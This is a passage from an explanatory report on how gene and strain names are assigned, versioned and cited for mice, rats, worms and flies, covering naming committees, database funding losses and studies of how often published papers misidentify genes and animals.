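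FlyBase lists at most ten synonyms at the top of a gene's page, each used in at least two papers, according to its *Gene Report* (2022). One of those for *wingless* is *Wnt*, which is also the name of the gene family it belongs to, so "Wnt" in an old paper could refer to the gene or the family. FlyBase warns against relying on automatic matching. Its "Jump to Gene" box treats unrecognised text as a synonym and opens the best match, which may not be the intended gene.

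### Versions of records, databases and rules

A reader who wants to know what a name meant in a particular year may need the record's history, the database release and the edition of the naming rules.

WormBase stored the history of a gene's record with the record. Each entry in the history has a date, a description of the event and an identifier for the person responsible. Bradnam's identifier, WBPerson1971, is attached to most of the initial set of *C. elegans* genes because he imported them.

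The mouse database keeps a similar history. Mouse Genome Informatics' *Table pub.mgd.mrk_history* (2023) describes a table of renamings, mergers, splits and similar events, with the date, reason and reference for each. The table had 817,702 rows in September 2023. But Mouse Genome Informatics' *Recent Changes to MGI's website* announces that the public page showing this history has been retired, and readers have to contact the staff instead. The history is still useful to curators, but a reader with an old paper is less likely to consult it.

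A database release is a numbered edition of everything in the database. FB2015_04, for example, is FlyBase's fourth release of 2015. FlyBase asks authors to quote the release number when they use its data, and it archives earlier releases, so a reader can look up a gene's record as it was when an author used it. WormBase numbered its releases in a single series, which ended with the 298th when the database closed.

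In the fly genome's release numbers, the whole number refers to the DNA sequence and the decimal to the gene models, so Release 3.2 has the same sequence as Release 3.1 but newer gene models. GenBank, a public archive of DNA sequences, stored one segment of the genome as AE003452.4 in both February 2003 (Release 3.1) and March 2004 (Release 3.2). The version number stayed the same because the sequence hadn't changed, even though FlyBase had revised its gene models. A paper that cited only AE003452.4 would leave readers unsure which gene models the work had used.

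The naming rules have versions too. The fly rules went from version 2.01 in April 1995 to version 9 in August 2004, each with a date and a note of what had changed. Some changes to the rules affect which name has priority. Version 9 accepted conference abstracts and entries in sequence archives as evidence that a name came first, but FlyBase now counts only peer-reviewed research papers. If one group put a name in a sequence archive and another published a different name in a journal a year later, the first group's name would normally have had priority in 2004, but the second group's would have it today. Someone who judged an old decision by the current rules might mistake it for an error.

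The International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice says that its current web edition takes precedence over all earlier ones. Mouse Genome Informatics' *Mouse Nomenclature Archive Page* keeps older editions, including the 2003, 2005 and 2013 rules for rearranged chromosomes. Such an archive takes little work to maintain, and without it readers couldn't tell whether an odd-looking name was a mistake or followed a rule that has since been dropped.

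### Research Resource Identifiers

Authors can cite a particular strain or stock by its Research Resource Identifier (RRID), whereas a gene identifier doesn't show which animals they used. RRIDs also cover other research materials, such as antibodies and software. An RRID begins with "RRID:", followed by an abbreviation for the organisation that keeps the record and usually that organisation's number for the item.

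| Species | Example | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | RRID:IMSR_JAX:000664 | C57BL/6J from the Jackson Laboratory |
| Fly | RRID:BDSC_3605 | A *w*[1118] stock at the Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center |
| Worm | RRID:WB-STRAIN:WBStrain00000001 | The wild-type strain N2 |

In the mouse example, IMSR is the international mouse catalogue, JAX is the Jackson Laboratory and 000664 is the laboratory's stock number. Stock centres did not have to renumber their animals to join the system, and customers can order the mice by stock number. The worm example uses WormBase's strain identifier. Sternberg and colleagues explain that WormBase began treating strains more formally when its curators started recording which ones are models of human disease.

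Authors normally put the RRID in the methods section after the ordinary name, so readers still get a name they can recognise. SciCrunch, a website that lists these codes, gives the citation for the mouse nomenclature pages as "Nomenclature (RRID:SCR_017511)". Searching for "Nomenclature" alone would be nearly useless, but searching for the code should find only papers that cite this resource.

The RRID is most useful when the ordinary name is incomplete. "C57BL/6 mice" could mean J mice, N mice or the substrain without alpha-synuclein, and RRID:IMSR_JAX:000664 rules out the last two. The mouse and fly codes each refer to a stock at one supplier, but the worm code refers to a strain, so it covers every laboratory's N2 colony. A laboratory that has made its own strain has to register it before citing it by RRID.

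### A correct code and the wrong animal

All of these identifiers point to a record, and a correct identifier does not show that the animal in the cage matches that record. An author can copy the right RRID from a supplier's website even though a technician has mixed up two cages, mice of another strain have entered the breeding colony, or a new mutation has spread through it since the animals arrived. Detecting these problems requires testing the animals, for example with a set of DNA markers such as MiniMUGA. Computer files are easier to check, because anyone can compute a file's content hash and compare it with a published one.

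A strain's recorded genotype can also be incomplete even when the animals belong to the strain named. The flies used for the fly genome project came from a strain usually described as *y*[1]; *cn*[1] *bw*[1] *sp*[1], which lists mutations in four genes. While annotating the genome, researchers found mutations in at least five others, *oc*, *LysC*, *MstProx*, *GstD5* and *Rh6*. FlyBase creates an allele record for each mutation found this way, so the strain's known genotype can become more complete over time. Before then, a geneticist could have cited the strain correctly without knowing that its *Rh6* gene was damaged.

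## Who assigns the names: committees, curators and registries

Gene names stay unique only if somebody compares each new name with the ones already in use. An international committee writes the rules for mouse names, the staff of the mouse database apply them, and a separate registry issues laboratory codes. Worm geneticists have mostly trusted one person at a time to approve names. Fly geneticists publish names first, and FlyBase's curators resolve any conflicts afterward. The databases pay their staff largely from public grants, and a FlyBase grant ended suddenly in 2025.

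### Mice: a committee for the rules and two people for the names

Mouse geneticists formed their nomenclature committee in 1939, when they had identified only 31 gene loci (positions of genes on chromosomes), according to Andrews's *Jackson Lab Mouse Geneticist To Chair International Nomenclature Committee*. The rules of Dunn, Gruneberg and Snell followed in 1940. Starting early probably made the work easier, because the committee had few old names to reconcile with the new rules.

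The committee revised the rules in 1963, 1973, 1981, 1989 and the 1990s, then rewrote them completely in 2000 to explain them more clearly. *Rules for Nomenclature of Genes, Genetic Markers, Alleles, and Mutations* (2005), by the International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice, says that some genes may keep names from earlier conventions, so a symbol that breaks today's rules may still be official.

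Rat geneticists published their own rules in 1992, and in 2003 the mouse and rat committees agreed to share one set. The International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice says the two committees review and update the rules every year, but the edition before September 2024 dated from September 2021. A three-year gap is probably not a bad thing, since authors have to learn each change.

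Mouse Genome Informatics' *Current Members of the International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice* listed 17 members from seven countries in April 2026. Six of them worked at the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, which runs Mouse Genome Informatics. Members serve for five years and can be re-elected once, according to a call for nominations from the Alliance of Genome Resources. They usually meet in person once a year, at a conference on mammalian genomes, and online once or twice more. The committee can choose an abbreviation for a new method of making mutations on that schedule, but it meets too rarely to help a researcher who needs a name within a month.

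Such requests go to the database staff. The Mouse Genomic Nomenclature Committee, which applies the rules at Mouse Genome Informatics, has only two members, Cynthia Smith and Monica McAndrews. *In the name of reproducibility* mentions another Jackson employee who approved new gene and mutation names until she retired in 2012.

Smith also chairs the international committee, and McAndrews has a seat on it because of her job. This overlap helps because the people who apply the rules find out which ones are unclear and can propose changes. But an author who disputes one of Smith's decisions might have to appeal to a committee she chairs.

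Elspeth Bruford has a seat as coordinator of the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which names human genes and so, in effect, many mouse genes. Her seat gives mouse geneticists a chance to hear about a change early and object. Rat gene names follow the human and mouse names. RGD's *Rat Nomenclature Guidelines* describes continual updates that bring rat symbols into line with them, and readers can list the changes for a chosen period.

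### The registry of laboratory codes

The codes in mouse and rat names, such as Unc and Mcw, have one to five letters and come from the International Laboratory Code Registry. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, maintain the registry, now through their Life Sciences and Biotechnology Program Area.

The registry used to belong to the Academies' Institute for Laboratory Animal Research. The institute later became a board, and a National Academies standing committee on animal health and conservation has since succeeded it. The mouse guidelines still refer researchers to the institute's old web page, so someone who follows them may have trouble finding the registry. The reorganisation did not affect the codes, because they contain nothing about the office that issued them.

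Researchers can also get a code through the mouse database. This is convenient, but the two offices have to work from the same list, or they could give two laboratories the same code.

### Worms: one trusted curator

Worm geneticists founded their stock centre, the Caenorhabditis Genetics Center, in 1979, the year Horvitz and colleagues published the naming rules. *Caenorhabditis nomenclature* explains that Don Riddle and Mark Edgley kept the central record of names from 1979 to 1992. Jonathan Hodgkin was "nomenclature czar" from 1992 to 2013. During that time, researchers sequenced the worm genome and started WormBase, and the naming system became a central part of the database. Tim Schedl, a geneticist at Washington University in St Louis, succeeded him.

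One curator can do this job because the workload is small. Schedl deals with about 180 new gene names a year, or three or four in a typical week, and laboratories number their own mutations. A single curator also sees every request, so similar cases are likely to get similar answers. The risk is that the curator leaves or makes a poor decision that nobody else reviews. Worm geneticists have changed curators twice without losing the system, though both times an experienced colleague was available.

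The curator and the stock centre, the Caenorhabditis Genetics Center, work closely together. *Caenorhabditis nomenclature*, the guide to the rules, has authors from both WormBase and the centre. Staff at the centre also use each laboratory's code to track that laboratory's activity. WormBase used to assign the codes, and the guide tells researchers to email WormBase for one. New laboratories can now request a code through a link on the centre's website, and the centre publishes the codes in lists sorted by laboratory head, strain code and allele code.

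### Flies: curators who act after publication

Fly geneticists don't need anyone's approval before they publish a gene name. FlyBase's curators read the paper afterwards and decide whether the name becomes official, mainly by checking who published first. A team at the University of Cambridge does most of this reading, along with the rest of the core work on genetic and phenotypic data.

Authors get more freedom and no paperwork under this arrangement. But if two groups choose the same symbol for different genes, the curators may not find out until both papers are in print. They can then change one gene's official symbol in the database, but not in the papers. The worm curator, by contrast, can prevent a clash by email before publication.

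### Registering a name before publication

Suppose a laboratory finds a stretch of mouse DNA that affects liver weight. Because liver weight is a measurable trait, geneticists call the stretch a quantitative trait locus, or QTL. The mouse committee requires researchers to map a QTL, showing roughly where it lies, before they name it. QTLs for liver weight already share the stem *Lwq*, so the new one only needs a number.

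The researchers can't work out this number by searching the database. If the last public entry were *Lwq10*, another laboratory might already hold *Lwq11* privately while its paper was under review. The researchers therefore propose the QTL on a web form, and the staff, who can see the private entries, assign the next free number.

For a gene, checking for duplicates also means asking whether the gene is new. A DNA sequence that looks like a new member of a gene family may be an allele of a known member, or another RNA copy made from it, so the International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice asks for care in interpreting database searches. Neither the software nor the curator can settle every case, as the two names *unc-10* and *rim-1* show, but a second person who looks at the evidence will catch some mistakes.

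Once the staff have approved a symbol, they can reserve it without making it public. Privacy is important because competitors might learn from a new name which gene a laboratory is working on. Without it, cautious researchers would probably wait until publication to request a name, and some would then find that the one they had used in every figure was already taken. If the paper for a reserved name never appears, there may be a gap in the numbers, but this is harmless because the numbers only have to be different.

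The Rat Genome Database (RGD) assigns a permanent identifier when a researcher registers a gene or QTL, and it keeps the data private until publication. The researcher can therefore print the identifier in the paper that first describes the gene or QTL.

Worm researchers request names by email. Sternberg and colleagues ask them to do this before they submit a manuscript, to avoid a later change of name and so that the database uses the same name as the paper. Schedl can then refuse a name that is already taken.

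### Why authors comply

None of these committees and curators can punish an author who ignores the rules, but a journal can refuse to print the paper. Mouse Genome Informatics' *Journals Enforcing Standard Nomenclature* praises journals that explain the naming rules in their instructions to authors and require official names for proteins, genes, alleles and strains in every article. It also invites readers to get in touch about their own journal's compliance.

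Public praise is a mild incentive for a journal. A requirement in the journal's instructions also has little effect unless someone checks the manuscript, and few editors could tell whether a full stop in a strain name should be a semicolon. By the time a paper reaches the journal, its authors may have used the wrong name for years in notebooks, talks and figure files.

Researchers have a more immediate reason to comply if they need something from the organisation that keeps the names. On the worm stock centre's website, existing laboratories register and new ones request a code, and only signed-in users can donate a strain. A new laboratory that wants to share its worms through the centre will therefore probably encounter the naming system in its first months, before it has published anything.

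Authors also want colleagues to find their work. When a gene's name is approved, the database lists the gene under the name used in the paper, so a search for that name leads to the paper. The researchers who used *twk-18* without approval lost the name. Losing a name inconveniences authors, but it inconveniences readers of old papers more, so the risk may not deter authors very much.

Laboratory codes give laboratories a small reward for registering their mutations, because the code becomes part of the name that every later paper uses. Curators can also use the code to find out whom to ask about the data.

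### The end of WormBase

Funders had wanted to merge the species databases for years. In June 2016 *Support Model Organism Databases!*, an appeal from the yeast database, the Saccharomyces Genome Database, described a plan by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to combine the databases and cut the funding of each by 30 per cent. The yeast researchers accepted that merging had advantages but warned that the cut would cripple curation. The same year, several databases founded the Alliance of Genome Resources to build shared software and a shared website.

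Sternberg and colleagues reported in 2024 that WormBase had less than half its 2010 funding, even before adjusting for inflation, and couldn't maintain its current level of service on its own. The Alliance had more money at the time. NIH's *Alliance Central* (2024) records a grant of $5,241,011 that year for this consortium of seven species databases and the Gene Ontology Consortium, which maintains a common vocabulary for describing what genes do.

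WormBase announced its closure on 23 July 2025, according to the date in the link given by the Alliance of Genome Resources' *Final Release of WormBase* (2025). Its final release, WS298, came out on 27 November 2025 (WormBase, 2025). ACGT gives July as the end of WormBase, but that was the month of the announcement.

The staff had time to plan. WormBase (2025) promised to keep its website as an archive, to offer backup copies of the databases, the website's software and every page, and to keep the old database system running until at least June 2026. Curators would continue to read papers, but new data might take several months to appear on the Alliance's website, and some curation might slow down. Data types that the Alliance couldn't yet store would remain available in the archive.

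Naming continued through the change. In April 2026, ACGT described Schedl as the curator of gene names for the worm data within the Alliance. The stock centre has a separate NIH grant, and its website still takes requests for laboratory codes. The greater danger is that readers won't realise the archive has stopped changing. If curators rename a worm gene in 2027, the archive will still show the old name as the official one. WormBase planned to add notices to some pages, directing readers to the matching Alliance pages.

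### FlyBase loses its grant

FlyBase had much less warning. The neuroscience news site The Transmitter reports in *Fly database secures funding for another year but future remains in flux* that the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of NIH, had supported FlyBase since 1992 through a grant to Harvard University. In May 2025 NIH terminated all its grants to Harvard. Teams at Indiana University and Cambridge had received their share of the grant through Harvard, so they lost it too.

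FlyBase (2025) told fly researchers that its last grant was worth more than $2 million a year. Harvard paid the staff for a few months, then refused to continue and laid off all eight of its FlyBase employees. Cambridge found money for one to two years from European fly laboratories, the university and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. Indiana found enough for one year, partly from the reserves of one professor, Thom Kaufman. By October 2025, after more gifts, FlyBase (2025) could promise to stay open for another year.

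In March 2026, FlyBase announced that NHGRI had restored funding for the American teams but not for Cambridge. The Cambridge curators now ask each laboratory for £200, €200 or $250 a year per fly researcher. Replacing the entire old grant would take contributions for about 8,000 researchers, though Cambridge needs only part of that sum. FlyBase warns that without regular contributions the database will "become frozen in its current state". It was still publishing new releases in June 2026.

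A funding freeze would damage some parts of the naming systems more than others. An established worm laboratory could go on naming mutations for years with the code it already has, but a new laboratory couldn't name any until somebody assigned it a code. Gene names need more central coordination, since somebody has to know which *unc* number comes next. Fly names would probably suffer most. Authors would still publish them, but nobody would decide which name came first, settle clashes or add new names to the list that authors consult. A naming system that may outlive its funding should therefore leave as little as possible for a central office to decide.

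### Who assigns names now

The mouse database has avoided a crisis of this kind, but its main grant has shrunk. NIH records show an award of $3,658,940 in 2020 (*Mouse Genome Database*) and $2,488,940 in 2024 (*Mouse Genome Database (MGD)*), a fall of 32 per cent before adjusting for inflation, though some of the work may have moved to the Alliance's budget. The 2024 record gives 31 January 2026 as the end of the project period, but Mouse Genome Informatics was still updating its database in August 2026.

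This grant funds naming along with everything else the database does. Mouse Genome Informatics' *MGI Current Funding Support* lists Smith among the grant's leaders, so she helps run the project that pays for naming as well as chairing the committee and applying its rules.

| | Who assigns gene names in 2026 | Where laboratory codes come from | Who pays for the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Mouse Genome Informatics staff | National Academies' registry or the mouse database | NHGRI |
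| Rat | Rat Genome Database staff, with the rat committee's help | Same as for mice | National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute |
| Worm | Tim Schedl, for the Alliance | Worm stock centre takes requests | NIH, through the Alliance |
| Fly | FlyBase curators, after publication | No codes | NHGRI for the American teams; gifts, contributions and UK grants for Cambridge |

Mouse and fly names both depend on NHGRI, so one policy change could affect both. NHGRI's *Genomic Community Resources Concept September 2025* (2025) proposes such a change. The institute would issue specific calls for applications so that it could manage its large investment more actively, and it would concentrate on operating and maintaining existing resources. It considers "new and unproven projects" inappropriate for the programme, even if they could become valuable, and directs them to general research grants. This may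 help the established databases, but anyone starting a new genetic registry would need other funding for its first years, when it would probably have the most errors to correct.

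## How often naming fails in published research

Committees and curators can give every gene and strain a unique name, but authors still have to include it in their papers and write it correctly. Several groups have counted how often authors fail to do this. They defined failure differently and studied different kinds of papers, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

### Finding out which animals a paper used

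Vasilevsky, Brush and colleagues (2013), in *On the reproducibility of science*, tried to identify the research materials, including organisms, antibodies and cell lines, in 238 articles from 84 journals. A material counted as identifiable if a curator could use the article, the papers it cited, public databases and suppliers' catalogues to work out how to obtain or re-create it. Curators needed a source and an unambiguous name or stock number for an unmodified strain, and everything known about the genotype, including the background, for a genetically modified one.

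By this standard, 54 per cent of the 1,703 materials were identifiable. (The abstract says that 54 per cent were not, but the results and tables contradict it.) Of the 428 organisms, 331 were identifiable, or 77 per cent. The figure was 87 per cent for zebrafish, 80 for flies, 67 for mice and 60 for rats. The worm result is unclear because the paper gives three percentages for worms and frogs together.

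The 77 per cent is probably too high for biology in general, since the zebrafish database contributed 86 of the articles and zebrafish had one of the best scores. Genetically modified organisms also scored much higher (83 per cent) than unmodified ones (46 per cent). Researchers presumably take more trouble over the mutation they are studying than over the normal animals they compare it with. But normal animals can differ too, as the alpha-synuclein deletion shows.

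The higher figure is partly due to curators. More than half of the modified strains already had a database record from an earlier paper, and only 60 per cent of organisms without a record could be identified. Even with records, the zebrafish database had to write to 29 per cent of authors over two months to find out what they had used.

Seventeen of the articles came from a single neuroscience laboratory that kept structured notes identifying every animal, but the articles identified only 47 per cent of them. The sample is small, but at least in this laboratory, the researchers had the information and left it out.

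Journals with strict reporting rules did no better than those with looser ones. Materials were identifiable in 45 per cent of cases under strict rules, 61 per cent under moderate rules and 55 per cent under loose rules. Only 17 papers came from strict journals, and the comparison would be misleading if those papers used more antibodies, which are harder to identify than organisms. One strict journal, the *Journal of Comparative Neurology*, required catalogue numbers for antibodies, and 58 per cent of its antibodies were identifiable, compared with 44 per cent overall. The rule may have helped a little, but many authors evidently ignored it and the journal still published their papers.

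### Whether RRIDs helped

Research Resource Identifiers (RRIDs), codes that authors can cite for a particular strain or stock, were a response to this problem. More than 25 journals began a trial of them in February 2014. *The Resource Identification Initiative* (Bandrowski, Brush and colleagues, 2015) compared articles from the participating journals in early 2013 with the first 100 papers to include RRIDs. The share of identifiable materials rose from roughly 50–60 per cent to 80–90 per cent.

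This comparison overstates the effect of asking for RRIDs, because every paper in the second group had at least one author who had agreed to supply them, and most authors hadn't. Journals that only mentioned RRIDs in their instructions got them from fewer than 1 per cent of authors. *Brain Research* sent letters to 671 authors and also got them from about 1 per cent. The *Journal of Comparative Neurology*, whose staff helped authors individually, got them from more than 90 per cent.

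RRIDs can't account for all of the improvement in organisms either. The 100 papers mentioned 139 organisms, 84 of them without an RRID. If 80 per cent were identifiable, that makes about 111, and RRIDs could have identified at most 55 of them. Readers must have recognised the rest from ordinary names and stock numbers. Either the editors' request made authors more careful in general, or the authors who complied were already careful.

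Of the 562 RRIDs that authors supplied, 96 per cent pointed to the correct item. Seven of the 55 organism codes were wrong. All seven were for mice, and in each case the author had given the mouse database's number for a gene or an allele instead of a strain. Those numbers all begin with "MGI:", whether they refer to a gene, an allele or a strain, which probably made the mistake easier. A third of the RRIDs had formatting errors, usually an extra space. In two cases typesetters deleted the codes after the first online version appeared.

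The most recent follow-up, *Do organisms need an impact factor?* (Piekniewska, Roelandse and colleagues, 2025), covers papers from 2011 to 2022 that mentioned one of five American stock centres, four for animals and one for antibodies used in monkey research. It counts a citation as findable if it gave an RRID, a stock number or the full official name, and as not findable if it gave only a nickname.

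| Stock centre's material | Findable in the first three years counted | Findable in 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | 48 of 81 (59%) | 1,160 of 1,325 (88%) |
| Zebrafish | 12 of 36 (33%) | 171 of 228 (75%) |
| Frogs | 3 of 12 (25%) | 39 of 67 (58%) |
| Salamanders | 0 of 37 (0%) | 23 of 65 (35%) |
| Monkey-research antibodies | 39 of 79 (49%) | 150 of 247 (61%) |

All the changes except the one for antibodies were statistically significant. But all five centres had joined the RRID scheme in some way, so there was no true control group. The zebrafish centre comes closest, because it never displayed RRIDs on its website or ran a sustained campaign for them. Its findable share rose by 42 percentage points, more than the share at the mouse centre, which did both. The mouse centre started higher and had less room to improve, but the zebrafish result still suggests that citation habits were getting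 better for other reasons too.

Several of the authors work for the stock centres or for SciCrunch, the company that runs the RRID website. They openly acknowledge that the study had no control. Their sample also leaves out every paper that failed to mention a stock centre, and those papers probably have the worst reporting. When the team wrote to 40 authors who had used nicknames, about half explained which animals they meant. The others didn't reply or said that the person who knew had left.

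Besides making searches easier, RRIDs may help researchers avoid problematic cell lines, such as contaminated ones. Bandrowski (2022), who heads SciCrunch, reports in *A decade of GigaScience* that Babic and colleagues counted such lines in about 500 papers that used RRIDs for their cells. The lines were 66 per cent rarer there than in papers without RRIDs. Researchers who look up a code see any warning attached to the record, so the codes may well have prevented some mistakes. But careful researchers would be more likely both to use RRIDs and to avoid bad cell lines, so part of the difference would probably exist without the codes.

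### Official names and nicknames

*Gene family matters*, a 2012 paper by the committee that names human genes, said that the use of the committee's symbols in papers reflected the symbols' value for unambiguous discussion, but it gave no figures for how often papers used them. Usage is hard to count because an unofficial symbol may refer to either of two genes, and a symbol that looks wrong today may have been official when the paper appeared.

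Stock-centre citations are easier to count, because the centre has a record of what it holds. According to Piekniewska and colleagues, 237 of 2,144 mouse citations (11 per cent) relied on the full official strain name, making it the least common way to identify a mouse from this centre. Another 381 gave only a nickname, and the rest gave a stock number or RRID. Zebrafish researchers relied on full names in 42 per cent of citations.

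Salamander researchers have no naming authority, and 75 per cent of their citations used only a nickname, compared with 29 per cent for zebrafish and 18 per cent for mice, which both have naming authorities. This fits the view that an authority improves naming, but salamander researchers are also a small group who nearly all use the same stock centre, so they may understand one another's nicknames. They also had not used stock numbers before the RRID scheme.

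Piekniewska and colleagues also estimated how long each kind of citation takes to trace. An RRID took between one and ten seconds, a catalogue number about a minute, and a nickname about three minutes, often with no useful result.

### Teaching programs to recognise gene names

Computer scientists measured a different kind of failure in the BioCreAtIvE competition. Each program received summaries of papers on yeast, flies or mice and had to list the database identifiers of the genes mentioned in the summaries. *Overview of BioCreAtIvE task 1B* (Hirschman, Colosimo and colleagues, 2005) describes tests of programs from eight groups on 250 summaries per species.

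The F-score combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of a program's answers that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the correct genes that it finds. The F-score is 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are high. If a program lists ten genes, eight of them correct, and misses two other correct genes, its precision, recall and F-score are all 0.8.

| | Yeast | Fly | Mouse |
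|---|---|---|---|
| Best F-score | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Median F-score | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Names that fit more than one gene | 168 | about 2,700 | about 1,900 |
| Names that are also common English words | 2 | 396 | 205 |
| F-score of the training examples | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Language software has improved a great deal since then, so the scores are out of date. They are still of interest because the same programs did better on some species than on others.

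Naming habits explain some of this. Fly geneticists let the discoverer choose the name, and the fly database's list of names included "white", "period", "not" and "was". One gene had the names "A", "Abnormal" and "Abnormal abdomen", and about twenty other genes could also be called "A". Groups that removed such names from the list by hand did well on flies, which is fairly direct evidence that ambiguous names had been causing errors. Mouse names were less ambiguous but averaged almost three words, and authors reword long names in ways that no list covers. Yeast names were usually a single word.

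The quality of the training examples may also explain the difference. The organisers made the examples automatically from the databases' gene lists, and the last row of the table gives their estimate of the examples' accuracy. Yeast had the most accurate examples and mouse the least, and the best programs' results followed the same order. The mouse examples left out 45 per cent of the genes that the summaries mentioned, because mouse curators record only genes for which a paper has enough evidence. Mouse papers also discuss human genes, which the programs were supposed to ignore. Ignoring them must be harder when the mouse gene has deliberately been given the human gene's name.

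So the competition supports the claim that short, distinctive names are easier for software to find, but it can't show how much of the gap between species comes from names. It also didn't include worms, so it doesn't test the claim that worm names are especially suitable for text mining.

*Evaluation of text-mining systems for biology* (2008) reports the results of a second competition, on human genes. The best single program scored 0.81, and a combination of all the programs scored 0.92 on the same names. This suggests that at least some of the errors came from the programs rather than the names.

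### Genes that turned into dates

Spreadsheet programs such as Excel automatically assign a data type to each cell, which can change a correctly entered gene symbol and lead an author to publish the wrong one. If a pasted list of human genes includes *SEPT1*, the program may change it to 1 September. It can also convert a label made of digits with an E in the middle, such as 2310009E13, to a number in scientific notation. Worm gene names can have the same problem, since *sep-1* also looks like a date.

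In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann and colleagues (2016) searched 35,175 Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Their software flagged suspicious files, and they opened each one to check. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6 per cent) had at least one gene name error. These errors were more common in prestigious journals, perhaps because their papers have more and larger data files.

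Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, found that errors had kept accumulating at the same rate after the 2016 report publicised the problem. They scanned papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers with Excel gene lists, or 30.9 per cent. Part of the increase since the 2016 report comes from better software, which also detected gene names that had been converted to five-digit numbers. These numbers appear because Excel stores a date as a count of days.

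*Gene Updater* (2022), which describes a tool for repairing the damage, reports a later and much smaller count. It found date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene symbols from June 2022, or 34.6 per cent. The count is of files rather than papers and covers only selected journals, so it doesn't show that errors had become more common, but it does make a large fall since 2020 unlikely.

All these figures count papers or files with at least one error. A single damaged name in a list of 20,000 genes is enough, so most of the gene names in an affected paper are probably correct. But a damaged name can be impossible to recover. Excel turns both *MARC1* and *MARCH1* into "Mar-01", so two different genes get the same label. *Gene Updater* could repair 78.6 per cent of the affected files, but not those where nothing else in the file showed which of the two genes was meant. A column of permanent identifiers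 would have prevented this ambiguity.

The committee for human gene names eventually changed the symbols. In 2020 *SEPT1* became *SEPTIN1* and *MARCH1* became *MARCHF1*. This was a considerable concession, because the committee aims to keep gene symbols stable, as the 2021 edition of *Genenames.org* stresses. But asking every biologist to change a spreadsheet setting was unlikely to work, while changing a few symbols would protect even authors who had never heard of the problem.

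The new symbols don't correct old files, and they prevent errors in new ones only if the author's gene list is up to date. The files from June 2022 still contained genes that the committee had renamed two years earlier, perhaps because the authors had used older lists.

### Missing substrains

A paper that gives only "C57BL/6" as the strain doesn't show which substrain's mutations the mice had. *Behavioral assessment of neuropsychiatric outcomes in rodent stroke models* (2025), a review, found that 33 of the 60 papers using C57BL/6 mice, or 55 per cent, mentioned the substrain. Three other mouse papers didn't name a strain. The review covers one narrow field. Readers can sometimes infer the substrain from the supplier, so the true loss of information may be somewhat smaller than 45 per cent.

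*Parallel universes of Black Six biology* (Kraev, 2014) cites a check of 79 genetically altered strains at the Jackson Laboratory for the gene *Nnt*, which is damaged in C57BL/6J. Nineteen strains had two normal copies, seven had one, and 53 had none. In those 53, a researcher who attributes an effect to the engineered mutation might be looking at the combined effect of that mutation and the damaged *Nnt*.

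Kraev argues that this has distorted biologists' ideas of which genes a mouse needs to survive. Mice without the enzyme glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase, for example, die on a C57BL/6J background but not on a mixed one. A researcher who used only C57BL/6J would call the enzyme's gene essential. Kraev suspects that *Nnt* explains the difference, which is plausible, but the backgrounds differ in many other genes, so the example doesn't show that *Nnt* is responsible.

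The clearest case of a changed result concerns the gene for JNK2, an enzyme in cells' response to stress. Laboratories disagreed about whether mice without JNK2 suffered more or less liver damage from an overdose of acetaminophen (paracetamol). *Mispairing C57BL/6 Substrains of Genetically Engineered Mice and Wild-Type Controls* (Bourdi, Davies and Pohl, 2011) traced the disagreement to the choice of normal mice. As *Genetic quality* explains, the mutants had a C57BL/6NJ background. They appeared to have more liver damage than C57BL/6J mice but had less than C57BL/6NJ mice. The N substrain is more vulnerable to the drug, and this had hidden the protective effect of losing JNK2.

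The researchers used the wrong control animals, and it isn't clear that an incomplete name caused the mistake. A full name would have let a reader spot the mismatch, but it would not have stopped anyone from choosing the wrong controls. If the researchers had called both groups "C57BL/6", the comparison would have looked sound.

Guidelines have done little to improve reporting. The ARRIVE guidelines tell authors what to report about animal experiments, including the strain. According to *Open Science 2.0*, more than a thousand journals endorsed the first version, but it had little effect, even when journals asked authors to complete the checklist. The organisers later revised the guidelines to make them easier to follow. *‘Invisible actors’*, a survey of cancer studies in mice, also found inadequate information about the animals, although every journal in the survey had endorsed ARRIVE.

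### Comparisons with and without a rule

Nearly all of these studies count failures. Researchers rarely compare similar authors with and without a particular rule, which they would have to do to learn whether the rule prevents failures.

The closest thing to such a comparison is about antibodies. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* (2020) used software to estimate how many of the antibodies in different journals' papers could be identified. Around 2016, *Cell* introduced a standard table in which authors list their materials with sources and identifiers, and *eLife* began using RRIDs.

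| Journal | Antibodies identifiable in 2014 | Antibodies identifiable in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| *Cell* | 11.1% | 96.7% |
| *eLife* | 27.2% | 89.6% |
| *PLoS One* | 22.7% | 32.2% |
| All journals | 21.8% | 43.3% |

Journals were not randomly assigned to these policies, and those that adopt one may also have more attentive editors. Still, a rise from 11 to 97 per cent is far too large for the general trend to explain. The table probably worked where ARRIVE did not because it has a space for each identifier, and an editor can see at a glance if one is empty.

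This is good evidence for requiring an identifier and checking that it is there, but it is much less useful for deciding how to construct a name. An antibody usually comes from a company with a catalogue, so the author only has to copy a number, whereas a mouse strain may have a long history that the author doesn't fully know.

The evidence that better identification would save money is weaker. Piekniewska and colleagues suggest that wider use of RRIDs could save about $3 billion of American research money a year. They take an estimate that half of research can't be reproduced, assume that unidentifiable materials are the largest cause, and multiply the resulting waste by the improvement they attribute to RRIDs. Their own zebrafish figures cast doubt on the last step, and a study with perfectly identified mice can still fail for many other reasons.

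Most naming rules in genetics have not been tested with even an imperfect comparison. None of these studies tests whether laboratory codes reduce the number of clashing allele names, or whether readers understand the mouse committee's full stops and semicolons. Someone could test the renaming of *SEPT1* and *MARCH1* by running the same software on papers from before and after 2020 and counting how often those genes turn into dates, with genes that kept their symbols as a comparison. Until researchers do more such work, the case for most individual rules will rest on reasoning about how names clash and on examples such as *twk-18*. That reasoning is often convincing, particularly for laboratory codes, but it is weaker for rules that depend on authors' care, because the counts show that authors often leave out information they have.

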